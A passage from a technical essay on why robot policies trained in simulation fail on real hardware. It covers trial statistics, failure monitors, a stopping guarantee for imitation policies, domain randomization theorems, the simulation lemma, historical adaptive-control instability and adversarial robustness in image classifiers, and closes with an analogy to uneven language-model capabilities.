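| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A robot that fails about a quarter of the time will complete every trial in about one of every 20 ten-trial tests. If a robot completes 20 trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 14%. A single failure in those 20 trials raises the limit to 22%.

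*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robot manipulation often consist of only 10 to 60 trials. For robot hands, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 trials per condition, without confidence intervals, is typical. Abuelsamen calculates that measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets these assumptions by resetting its simulator before every episode, but on a real robot, motor heat and gear wear carry over from one trial to the next. One Unitree Go2 overheated after 19 minutes of walking. If an engineer had split that walk into one-minute trials without letting the motors cool, the first 18 would have succeeded. The formula would then put the failure rate below about 15%, even though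 the robot was about to shut down.

Repeated trials with the same policy or object can also be correlated. Minitaur's best group of controllers succeeded in all nine runs, three for each of three controllers. If all nine runs were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 28%. If each controller's three runs always had the same outcome, there would be only three independent trials, and the limit would be 63%. Similarly, Abuelsamen notes that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts.

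Even many independent trials support a conclusion only about the conditions tested. A thousand successful walks on a dry floor don't show how well the robot will walk on a wet one.

### Detecting trouble while the robot is running

A monitor can check the simulator's predictions against what the robot actually does. At each step, it calculates

$$e_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t)\rVert,$$

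the difference between the measured next state and the one that the simulator predicts from the current state and command. A large error suggests that something is acting on the robot that the simulator lacks, though not what it is.

The difficulty is choosing when to raise an alarm. A monitor that checks 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the robot will stop without cause about 18 times an hour. Requiring several large errors in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones. This monitor would also miss an overheating motor because it doesn't measure temperature.

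Another kind of monitor flags inputs unlike those in training, for example by measuring their distance from the training data. It can raise a false alarm when the policy can handle an unfamiliar input. Peng and colleagues' policy successfully pushed a puck with a bag of chips attached, although it had not been trained on one. The monitor can also miss a wrong input that resembles the training data, such as an ordinary walking speed reported by a biased sensor.

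A monitor that predicts falls needs examples of them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained neural networks to simulate the four-legged ANYmal from 10,000 recorded steps with no falls. The networks predicted new recordings accurately. But policies trained inside them fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics simulator, and the networks predicted at most 12% of those falls 0.2 seconds ahead. The failed policies had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as a working policy did, so checking that distance might have given a better warning.

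### A guarantee for knowing when to stop

*Learning When to Stop*, from May 2026, proves that a policy can detect when its training no longer determines what to do, no matter how much the dynamics have changed. The policy learns to imitate an expert from recordings that include the expert's states and actions in a training environment but only the expert's states in the new environment.

The method, SeqRejectron, first finds all the candidate policies that match the expert's recorded actions. It picks one, $\pi_0$, to control the robot and a small group $\Phi$ of others, called validators, to check it. The robot stops at step

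$$\tau = \min\{h : \pi(s_h) \ne \pi_0(s_h) \text{ for some } \pi \in \Phi\},$$

the first time a validator would choose a different action. If policies that fit the training data equally well disagree, those data can't settle which action the expert would take.

The recordings from the new environment help choose the validators. The expert's policy is among the candidates, so the robot should stop before $\pi_0$ disagrees with any of them. A small group of validators is enough, by symmetry. If $K$ validators and one more candidate are drawn at random from the same distribution, the probability that the extra candidate is the first to disagree with $\pi_0$ is at most $1/(K+1)$. The paper extends this argument to a group that works for every candidate on nearly all the recordings.

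The guarantee has two parts. The policy rarely stops in the training environment, and before it stops in the new one, it does almost as well as the expert. With $n$ recordings from each environment, both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a fraction of the highest possible cost) shrink roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length of an episode does not appear separately.

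The method can require a lot of data. With a million candidates and 58,000 recordings from each environment, the paper's formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that the policy stops in at most 7% of training runs and that its extra cost is at most 28% of the maximum. Worst-case guarantees like this are often pessimistic, so the method may do better in practice.

The assumptions are harder to meet on a robot that has just encountered a missing effect. Someone must already have recorded an expert coping with the new conditions. The state must also include everything relevant, so the guarantee does not cover an unmeasured motor temperature. And the policy may stop very often unless the new environment is similar enough to the training one.

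The basic guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the policy stops. A second version covers that period too, but assumes the expert takes over immediately. That assumption is reasonable for a car with an attentive driver, but a person can't take over a humanoid's balance in the middle of a step.

### Why a walking robot can't just stop

When a monitor raises an alarm, a robot arm can often hold its position, but a walking robot that freezes will usually fall because it has to keep stepping to stay upright. By the earlier balance formula, a robot whose center of mass is 65 cm above the ground must place a foot 26 cm ahead to stop from 1 m/s and 51 cm ahead to stop from 2 m/s. It also needs time to swing the foot there, and any lean keeps growing while the monitor computes its result. A robot in midair during a jump or flip can't stop until it lands.

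Stopping requires another policy that can bring the robot safely to rest. If engineers train that policy in the same simulator, it may fail because of the same missing effect. An earlier alarm is more useful because a robot that slows down at the first sign of trouble needs a shorter step to stop. Engineers can test the stopping policy on hardware at low speed, with the robot on a safety line, before relying on it.

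### Failures that nobody publishes

Papers often describe failures without reporting how many there were, which makes it hard to estimate how common each cause is. Selecting the best policy also introduces bias. Khor and Weng write that engineers commonly try several trained policies on the robot and keep one that works. Suppose 20 policies each succeed half the time, and each gets five trials. The chance that at least one succeeds in all five is 47%. A paper that reports only that policy would make it look far more reliable than it is, unless the researchers test it again with new trials.

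In *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, O’Shei (2026) criticizes lab reports that include only successful grasps. In November 2026, O’Shei described plans for RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face that would offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots, including Unitree G1 humanoids. The partners intend to publish every attempt, failed or not.

Some public data already include failures. RoboMIND, which *Physical AI* lists among the large public datasets, has 107,000 recordings of four kinds of robot performing 479 tasks, and some of the recordings show failed attempts. Researchers can request access to it. *RoboWorld* (2026) used published test episodes from the RoboArena project to check whether a learned simulator's ranking of policies matched the ranking from real trials.

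To trace a failure to a motor or a delay, researchers need more than a video and a note that the attempt failed. *Physical AI* recommends recording both the commands the policy sent and the actions the robot carried out. For the failures in legged robots, a useful log would also include precise timing, motor currents and temperatures, and battery voltage.

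## What do these failures show about robustness that depends on anticipating variation?

Real trials cover only the conditions that someone thought to test, so engineers also want a mathematical guarantee. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) gave one for domain randomization in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They proved that a policy trained on randomized simulations, without any real data, can do nearly as well on the real robot as the best possible policy. However, the proof assumes that the real robot is one of the simulated ones, which is false whenever the simulator leaves out a physical effect.

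### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a collection of $M$ worlds that share the same states and actions but have different dynamics. Each training episode takes place in a world drawn at random, and they assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward. They measure how far a policy $\pi$ falls short on the real robot by

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}},$$

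where $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the policy's expected total reward over $H$ steps and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is the most that any policy could earn there. This compares two policies on one robot, whereas the performance gap compares one policy in two places.

The first step of the proof is short. Imagine a policy that loses at most $C$ in every one of the $M$ worlds, perhaps because it starts by finding out which world it is in. Its losses add up to at most $MC$. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its losses can't add up to more than that. None of them is negative, so even if the whole loss fell on the real world,

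$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \le MC.$$

The rest of the proof constructs such an exploring policy and limits its losses. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the result is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

The $O$ leaves out a constant factor. $D$ is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get between the two situations that are hardest to connect. The loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, while the available reward grows with $H$ itself, so if an episode is 100 times longer, the loss per step is about a tenth as large. When every pair of worlds differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows more slowly, with a power of $\log H$.

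The theorem also requires that the policy have memory, which it needs to identify which world it is in, and that the diameter $D$ be finite. Chen and colleagues show that if $D$ is infinite, the loss can be proportional to $H$, which makes the guarantee useless. A robot that can't get up after a fall, or that has broken a gear, can't return to its earlier situation, so the theorem doesn't cover it even if the simulator is otherwise perfect.

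The numbers are also discouraging. Take 100 worlds and a diameter of 50 steps, or one second at 50 commands a second. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the bound drops below the trivial limit of $H$ only when

$$H > D^2M^3 = 2.5 \text{ billion steps},$$

which is about 19 months of continuous operation. A simulator with 20 settings at three values each has 3.5 billion worlds, not 100. The theorem helps explain why randomization can work, but it doesn't predict how well a particular robot will do. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) partly blames the poor scaling on the fact that uniform randomization ignores any existing data from the real robot, and studies fitting the distribution to such data instead.

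When settings vary continuously, Chen and colleagues' bound grows as worlds close to the real one become rarer in training, even if the training ranges include the true values.

Xu and Tran (2026) write in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* that, to their knowledge, all such bounds require at least a finite set of possible actions. Most robots have a continuous range of actions, including the motorized cart for which they trained a policy to swing a pendulum upright. Their first policy worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor between almost −10 and +10 volts within 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped and broke a plastic wheel about two seconds into the run.

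Xu and Tran then smoothed the commands, randomized the settings that mattered most and widened the ranges gradually during training. The new policy swung the pendulum high enough in all their experiments, though no theorem guaranteed that it would. The simulator's equations did not model the wheel slipping or breaking, and the researchers did not need to add this because smoother commands avoided the problem.

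### What a small error at every step allows

The proof bounds the sum of the losses in the $M$ simulated worlds. If the real robot is not one of those worlds, the bound does not cover its loss, so the trained policy could do well in every simulated world and still have an arbitrarily large loss on the robot.

A different guarantee applies if the real robot is close to a simulated one. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, for any situation and action, between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any outcome of the next step. Mathematicians call this difference the total variation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, a classic result called the simulation lemma limits the difference between one policy's returns in the two systems to

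$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 99. The highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so an error of one percentage point per step could eliminate almost all of the return.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the classic formula is too pessimistic. It lets errors of 0.01 accumulate to more than 1 after 100 steps, although no probability can exceed 1. The exact limit is

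$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} \approx 49.7.$$

This still compares one policy in two systems. An engineer would rather know how much worse the trained policy performs on the real robot than the best policy for that robot. Lobel and Parr's bound on that loss is twice as large, 99.5 out of 100, so the improved formula also guarantees almost nothing here.

An example shows how the loss can become so large. A robot that can use either of two gaits earns 1 point per step while it is on its feet and nothing after a fall.

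| Gait | Chance of falling per step, simulated | Chance of falling per step, real | Return in simulation | Return on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 50.3 | 100 |
| B | Just under 1% | Just under 2% | Slightly above 50.3 | About 34 |

Training picks gait B because it scores slightly better in simulation. The simulator is never wrong by more than one percentage point, yet choosing gait B loses about 66 points.

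This is close to a worst case because the errors favor the wrong gait at every step and the robot never recovers from a fall. If it had a 10% chance of getting up at each step, a 1% chance of falling would cause a loss of about 8 points instead of 50. Recovery matters here for the same reason that Chen and colleagues needed a finite diameter.

Total variation also counts differences that don't matter. If a puck's next position varies randomly by about 1 mm, shifting the average by only 0.025 mm gives an error of 0.01. If the motion has no randomness, any shift, however small, gives the largest possible error, 1. Yet feedback can correct such differences, as it did for Peng and colleagues' arm.

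The bound therefore shows that a small error per step is not enough to guarantee success, and that robots also need feedback and the ability to recover from errors. It does not imply that they will fail.

A slightly lower reward is usually acceptable, but slightly exceeding a safety limit can trip a protection system or break a gear. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulated environment is arbitrarily close to the real one, but a policy trained with domain randomization still exceeds a safety limit in reality, no matter which mixture of environments it was trained on. Only one action is safe in the real environment, and the trained policy never takes it because another action earns more reward.

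Imitation has a similar weakness. *Learning When to Stop* points out that even unlimited recordings of an expert may not help if the new dynamics take the robot into states absent from the recordings.

### Adaptive controllers that went unstable

Control engineers met the same difficulty in the early 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, so it can control a machine whose properties are partly unknown. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers would be stable for any values of the unknown constants in the machine's equations, provided the form of those equations was known.

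Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested these controllers on machines that broke the last condition. In their main example, the controller assumed that the output $y$ followed

$$\dot y = -a\,y + b\,u, \qquad u = k_y\,y + k_r\,r,$$

where $u$ is the input, $r$ is the command, and $a$ and $b$ are unknown constants (in fact 1 and 2). It compared the measured output with the output $y_m$ of an ideal machine and changed its two gains according to the error $e = y - y_m$:

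$$\dot k_y = -y\,e, \qquad \dot k_r = -r\,e.$$

The simulated machine also had a fast, well-damped lag between input and output, which the controller's equations left out:

$$\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

Here $s$ is the variable control engineers use in place of a time derivative. The lag delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds but doesn't change where the output settles. Every negative value of $k_y$ gives a stable loop without the lag, but the lag makes a loop with fixed gains unstable once $k_y$ falls below about −17.

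| Command | Disturbance in the measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | $k_y$ drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 | $k_y$ drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 rad/s, the loop's response arrives half a cycle late, so corrections push in the wrong direction and adaptation makes the error grow.

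The drift, by contrast, comes from a ripple in the measurement that appears in both $y$ and $e$. The rule for $k_y$ multiplies $y$ by $e$, and a ripple times itself is never negative, so on average the rule keeps pushing $k_y$ the same way. Meanwhile, the output seems to have settled until the loop goes unstable. A smaller disturbance only postpones this. According to Rohrs and colleagues, halving the disturbance makes the process take about four times as long.

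The unknown constants in this example resemble the settings an engineer randomizes in a simulator, and the lag resembles an effect missing from the simulator. Proofs that covered every value of the constants gave no protection against the lag. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly treats unmodeled dynamics in control and unseen data in machine learning as two kinds of unforeseen disturbance.

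Researchers disagreed about how much the example proved. In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability". The 1985 version limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published and allowed for their use with safety nets such as a backup controller.

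In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a prominent researcher in adaptive control, blamed the commands more than the algorithm. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. In the example, any pair with $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$ gives the correct steady output, so $k_y = -1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ give the same steady output as $k_y = -10$ and $k_r = 10.5$, and a small disturbance can move the gains along this line. Åström recommended using commands that vary strongly enough at low frequencies, or switching adaptation off when the data contain too little information.

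Later work made such remedies more precise. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, listed the example among several failures that researchers had to explain and prevent before engineers could trust adaptive control. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that keeping the gains within fixed limits keeps all signals bounded for any command, for a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes the lag in the original example. Someone still has to choose the limits, and the controller can perform poorly even when all signals stay bounded.

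Most robot policies run with fixed weights, so Rohrs's example doesn't show that they will drift in this way. The closer parallel is a wrong interpretation, as when the estimator attributed a brake's drag to extra mass. The history of adaptive control is also somewhat encouraging, because engineers learned to restrict adaptation and to guarantee stability for whole classes of errors without listing every possible lag. The small-gain condition provides the same kind of guarantee for a joint controller.

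### Does preparing for some disturbances make others worse?

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued more generally in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) that systems optimized to withstand the disturbances their designers expect become very sensitive to unexpected disturbances and to design flaws. In one of their models, sparks land mostly in one part of a forest, and an optimizer arranges the trees and firebreaks to save as much timber as possible. The resulting dense forest loses little to the usual sparks, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a large area.

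In a simple model of the trade-off, a designer divides one unit of protection between two disturbances, and the damage from each event is 1 divided by the share of protection against that disturbance. If the first disturbance causes 90% of the events and the second causes 10%, giving 75% of the protection to the first and 25% to the second minimizes average damage.

| How often each disturbance occurs | Average damage, equal shares | Average damage, optimized shares |
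|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10%, as expected | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% and 90% | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Optimizing for the assumed frequencies of two disturbances reduces the expected damage by 20%, but nearly doubles it if the frequencies are reversed. The design would have no protection against a third disturbance that the designer never considered.

Feedback loops have an exact version of this trade-off, which Hendrik Bode published in 1945. Let $S(\omega)$ be the factor by which a loop multiplies a disturbance at frequency $\omega$. If the machine is stable without feedback and its response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, then

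$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

A feedback loop that reduces disturbances tenfold at frequencies up to 5 rad/s must amplify disturbances at other frequencies. If it spreads the amplification evenly from 5 to 25 rad/s, disturbances there grow by about 78%. The trade-off is worse for a machine that falls over without feedback, such as a standing humanoid, because the total amplification across frequencies, measured on a log scale, must exceed the total reduction.

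The robot evidence supports part of Carlson and Doyle's argument. It shows that preparing for one disturbance often leaves a robot unprepared for another. Random pushes didn't prepare Minitaur for latency, and randomized friction didn't prepare TOCABI for a soft mat. Their stronger claim is that preparation makes the robot more fragile than it would otherwise be. To test that, researchers have to compare how policies trained with and without variation handle an effect that was absent from both kinds of training.

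Xie and colleagues' simulated tests come close to addressing this question. Their randomized settings did not include sideways pushes. With randomization, the strongest sideways push that two Laikago designs could withstand fell by at least a third on average, though each average covers only three policies.

Pinto and colleagues found the opposite, since practice against an adversary also prepared their policies for unfamiliar masses and friction levels. A fixed amount of protection, as in the calculation above, is a poor description of what a neural network can learn, because practice against one disturbance can teach a skill, such as a quick recovery step, that also helps with others. The idea of a fixed amount fits physical limits such as motor torque better, because torque that a robot uses to hold a stiff posture isn't available to catch a fall.

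Carlson and Doyle's point about design flaws fits the robots better. A policy that pinched parts between pads with a friction coefficient of 100, or planned a jump that needed more torque than any motor could produce, had become highly tuned to an error in its simulator. Optimization caused this tuning, and randomization can weaken it, as it seems to have done for Tan and colleagues' Minitaur controllers. But a policy remains fragile to any error that all the simulated worlds share.

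### Image classifiers and unforeseen attacks

Research on image classifiers provides a cleaner test, because researchers can train a network against one kind of disturbance and measure its accuracy under many others. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the network misidentifies it. Adversarial training teaches the network with such images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

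Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $\ell$ is a penalty for mistakes. The attacker chooses the change $\delta$ but cannot alter any pixel by more than $\epsilon$, which is often 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255.

A change that looks small to a person can still exceed this limit. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes the pixels along it by 255 levels. Training with a limit of 8 therefore never includes such an image, just as varying a simulated floor's friction never makes it sink.

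In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and colleagues introduced other kinds of attack, including some that imitate fog and snow. Defenses of the time provided little protection against them. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, their related study from the same year, found that for some pairs of attacks, though not all, training a network against one made it more vulnerable to the other. This is direct evidence for Carlson and Doyle's stronger claim.

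Later results are more favorable to broad training. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi trained networks against any change that would be hard for a person to notice, as estimated by another neural network. They then tested the networks on five kinds of attack not used in training. When the attacker could choose the worst of the five for each image, their method was more than twice as accurate as the next best. A 2023 revision of the work on unforeseen adversaries added 18 new attacks. It found that the usual robustness scores did not capture performance on unforeseen attacks, but that some training methods improved that performance.

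Robustness depended on how the trainers described the disturbances as well as how many they included. A limit based on perception included many image changes that people barely notice but that a limit on each pixel excluded. For robots, random neural networks similarly describe disturbances by their effect on motion, although they can't represent a torque limit.

The comparison with robots is imperfect because an attacker searches for the image that does the most harm, while soft floors and worn gears are not chosen to cause failure. Accuracy under attack may therefore make a system look more fragile than it would be under ordinary unexpected conditions. However, robot training also involves a search, for reward, which can lead the robot to the conditions that the simulator represents worst.

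### Breadth, better models or real experience

Researchers draw different conclusions from these failures. Some expect that broad enough training will eventually produce general robustness. Tobin and colleagues offered an early version of this idea when they suggested that reality could look to a model like one more variation of the simulator, and LocoFormer applied it to 100,000 simulated bodies. The best argument for this view is that a policy can handle an effect missing from its training if it has learned the behavior that the effect requires. A robot that has practiced lifting its feet over rigid bumps may also cross a mattress. A robot using rapid motor adaptation carried twice the largest payload from its training, and OpenAI's robot hand kept turning a cube while wearing a rubber glove.

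Training in more varied simulations helps only if something in that training rewards the right behavior. A policy trained on many different bodies and floors won't learn to let a motor cool if the simulated motors never heat up. Future simulators could broaden the training by including heat, wear and power supplies, but someone would first have to model those effects.

The main argument for modeling the important mechanisms is that an accurate model of the right effect can achieve what general variation does not. Kovalev and colleagues fitted an actuator model to recorded joint movements, without torque sensors, and trained a walking policy with it. Over ten runs on the real robot, the policy traveled 46% farther on average and strayed 75% less in direction than one trained with the default actuator model. Together with the results from ANYmal, Minitaur and the humanoid on sand, this is strong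 evidence for the argument.

The published evidence probably makes modeling look somewhat better than it is. Researchers usually write about a mechanism after they have suspected it, modeled it and seen the robot improve. They have less reason to write about weeks spent on a plausible mechanism that turned out not to matter. Modeling also doesn't help with effects that nobody suspects, and it isn't always necessary, since Xu and Tran's cart needed no model of a breaking wheel.

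Others conclude that robots need large amounts of real experience, especially for handling objects. The robotics company Generalist AI argues that recordings of people knitting, peeling potatoes and painting miniatures capture reflexes and small corrections. It reports that models trained on such data adapt faster, recover better from errors and succeed more often. The company has a commercial interest in this approach, but its basic reasoning is sound, because real contact includes friction, softness and slipping that a simulator may leave out, even if nobody has identified them.

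Real data have a limited range too. Recordings from new robots in a cool laboratory contain little wear or overheating, and skilled people rarely demonstrate serious failures. Data from human hands also don't show how a particular robot's gears and motors behave. Learning directly on the robot avoids that problem, but the ASAP project broke two humanoids while collecting recordings. Real experience also isn't always necessary, since robots trained only in simulation have run on beaches, hiked through mountains and assembled gears.

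These positions are partly compatible, because the failures differ. Training on broad variation works best when many effects require the same behavior, such as a cautious step or a firmer grip. A specific model is more useful when the robot must stay within a limit it can't sense, such as a gear's strength. Real data are the most direct way to discover an effect that nobody anticipated. The claim that any one of these approaches is sufficient has the weakest support, since the most successful projects usually combined at least two.

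### The same idea applied to language models

In November 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee used the gap between simulation and reality to explain why AI models had advanced so unevenly (*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*). Programming languages have precise rules, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, so the skills a model practices in training carry over to real programs and proofs. But lawyers and salespeople deal with other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee expects this difficulty to slow the automation of such work, as it has slowed progress on robots that handle ropes or half-full glasses.

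The comparison is useful for work that depends on how other people respond, but it is weaker in mathematics. A proof checker applies the actual rules of mathematics, whereas a simulated floor only approximates a real one. Rapid progress in mathematics may owe as much to reliable, easily obtained feedback as to realistic practice. Language models also learn from enormous amounts of text written by people before they practice any task, whereas many of the robot policies discussed here learned only in simulation.

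Lee also overstates the contrast between walking and hammering, relying on a remark by Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, that "the floor doesn't do anything". That is nearly true of concrete, but sand sinks under a foot and a gym mat bends. Even on a hard floor, a robot can overheat or respond late to its commands.
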